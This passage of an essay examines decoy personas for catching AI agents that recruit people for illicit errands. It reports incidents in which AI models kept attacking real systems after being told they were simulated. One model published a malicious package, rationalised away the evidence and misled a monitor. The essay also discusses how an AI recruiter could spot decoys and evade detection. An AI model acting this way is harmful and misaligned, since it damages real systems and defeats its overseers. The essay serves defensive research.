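Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real systems as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they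 were real.

Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record after changing what it could see. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to admit possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model with no task to finish, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Apparently, Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but explained it away when accepting it would have meant stopping.

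Another Anthropic model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it kept attacking. Both cases give some hope to people who run decoys, because an AI recruiter that badly needs help might explain away its doubts about a candidate in the same way. But neither model faced a penalty for carrying on. If a recruiter loses nothing by dropping one doubtful candidate but could lose its whole plan by hiring a decoy, the same bias might make it more cautious.

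Mythos 5 also ran into a problem that an agent might hire someone to solve. It tried to find the money to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider. A decoy recruit offering help with phone numbers would have been relevant, but Mythos 5 solved the problem without approaching anyone.

The mistaken belief that everything is simulated would also make a decoy's evidence harder to interpret. Suppose an AI recruiter asks a decoy to steal a laptop while reasoning that the decoy is obviously part of a test. The developer might conclude that the model would never have asked a real person. That conclusion would be unsafe, because Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way while real companies were installing its package. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which wrongly accepted that the environment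 was simulated and would have missed the incident.

### Human and AI recruiters as judges of character

Tracebit calls AI attackers an existential threat to its business, partly because a model can take in vast amounts of data when it judges whether something is a decoy. The same ability would help an AI recruiter recognise decoy personas. A human recruiter talking to ten candidates may forget what one of them said months earlier, but an AI recruiter can reread all of a candidate's messages before each reply, compare them with public information about that person, and do this for thousands of people at little cost.

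An AI recruiter can also wrongly reject many real people and still have enough candidates. Suppose 100,000 people on a site offer to do odd jobs, 1,000 of them are decoys, and the recruiter wants to hire 20. If it picks at random, it has about an 18 percent chance of hiring at least one decoy. Now suppose it can recognise 90 percent of decoys but also suspects 10 percent of real people. If it rejects everyone it suspects, it loses 9,900 real people, but 89,100 remain with only 100 decoys among them, and the chance of hiring a decoy falls to about 2 percent.

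The result depends on how well the recruiter tells decoys from real people. If it also suspected 90 percent of real people, 100 decoys would remain among 10,000 candidates, and its risk would be 18 percent again. *Hacking the Hackers* reports how often models recognised traps but not how often they suspected harmless lines, so it can't show which of these recruiters a current model would resemble. Rejecting people also becomes harder when the recruiter needs someone unusual, such as a technician with access to one particular building, because it may find only three candidates and have to take the one it trusts least.

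An AI recruiter can spread its contacts over many identities, so that a decoy exposes only one account and one errand. A human can do this too, but has to keep the identities separate in his head. The AI's identities may still share habits of wording. Pasquini and colleagues found that a model keeps these habits even when told to lie about its name, so investigators might be able to tell that 20 supposed employers all use the same model. Because millions of people use a popular model to write messages, investigators would need other evidence, such as a shared payment account, to show that one agent was behind all 20 employers.

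An AI recruiter can't use the tests that clandestine groups have relied on most, such as shared memories of a war or a week together in a safe house. It could pay someone to meet candidates, but it would first have to recruit that person, who might also be a decoy. Human recruiters who work only online can't use these tests either, so in practice the AI is at a disadvantage only compared with the most careful groups.

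A chatbot that has talked to a possible recruit every evening for a year shares a history with that person, and would trust them more than a newly invented persona.

Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) note in *Honeyval* that defenders, too, increasingly use language models to simulate the systems behind honeypots, which lets them offer an attacker much more to interact with at little risk to themselves. A model could also keep a persona's history consistent for months. In *HoneyContent*, a position paper rather than an experiment, Pappa and Roberts suggest that a connected storyline could make a decoy seem more authentic to both human and AI attackers. The idea fits recruitment well, since a persona is largely a story.

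Defenders also have a better chance to practise. They can show a draft persona to the commercial models that a recruiter might use, ask what seems wrong with it, and revise it hundreds of times before it goes online. An AI recruiter gets no feedback on whether a candidate it dropped was a decoy, so it can't easily learn how accurate its judgements are. The defenders' advantage may not last long, because newer models may detect personas that fool current ones.

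Using real volunteers avoids much of this contest. If someone who already takes odd jobs online agreed in advance to pass suspicious offers to investigators, an AI recruiter could detect him only from what he did after an offer arrived. But finding volunteers is harder than copying software, and volunteers take on risks. A volunteer who keeps talking to a recruiter at the investigators' request is an informant and needs someone to look after his safety and tell him when to stop.

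### Announcing decoys or keeping them secret

An operator has to keep individual decoys secret but can announce that some exist. Tracebit's results are the best argument for doing so. If a one-sentence warning can cut an attacker's success rate from 20 to 3 percent, a job site could try stating publicly that some of its workers are decoys. This would cost almost nothing and might work with very few decoys.

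Secrecy is most justified when the aim is to find out whether AI recruiters exist at all. An agent warned about decoys might leave the site, recruit among people it already knows, or confine itself to innocent-looking tasks. The operator would then see fewer approaches and might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. But complete secrecy is unlikely to last. Tracebit expects its own research to enter the training data of new models before long, and a public programme has to tell the people who pay for it something about its work.

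Evaluation awareness looks less worrying when the aim is deterrence. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched can pass a laboratory test and misbehave afterwards. But if the same model were recruiting on a site where anyone might be a decoy, and it couldn't tell which workers were fake, it would have to behave well with everyone. This would protect people unless the model learned to identify the decoys, in which case it could avoid them and continue recruiting real workers.

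Tracebit's fake report raises the possibility that a site might bluff by announcing decoys it does not have. This would be a poor policy for a public body, which would lose credibility if the truth came out. It could also drive away honest employers whose agents took the warning seriously, and workers would lose the jobs those employers offered.

A marketplace that mainly wants to protect its workers should probably announce its decoys. A research body looking for the first AI recruiter might publish the size of its programme but not the sites it uses. Neither has much evidence about how recruiters would react. A marketplace could gather some by displaying a warning in a randomly chosen half of its cities, keeping the same number of decoys in every city, and comparing the two halves.

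| Effect of the warning | Illicit offers to decoys | Illicit offers that real workers report |
|---|---|---|
| It deters recruiters | Fewer | Fewer |
| It makes recruiters better at avoiding decoys | Fewer | About the same |
| It has no effect | About the same | About the same |

Reports from workers would need to be interpreted carefully, because the warning might also prompt workers to report offers they would previously have ignored. Recruiters might also move to cities without the warning, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. The marketplace could check for this by comparing the total number of illicit offers across all its cities before and after the experiment began.
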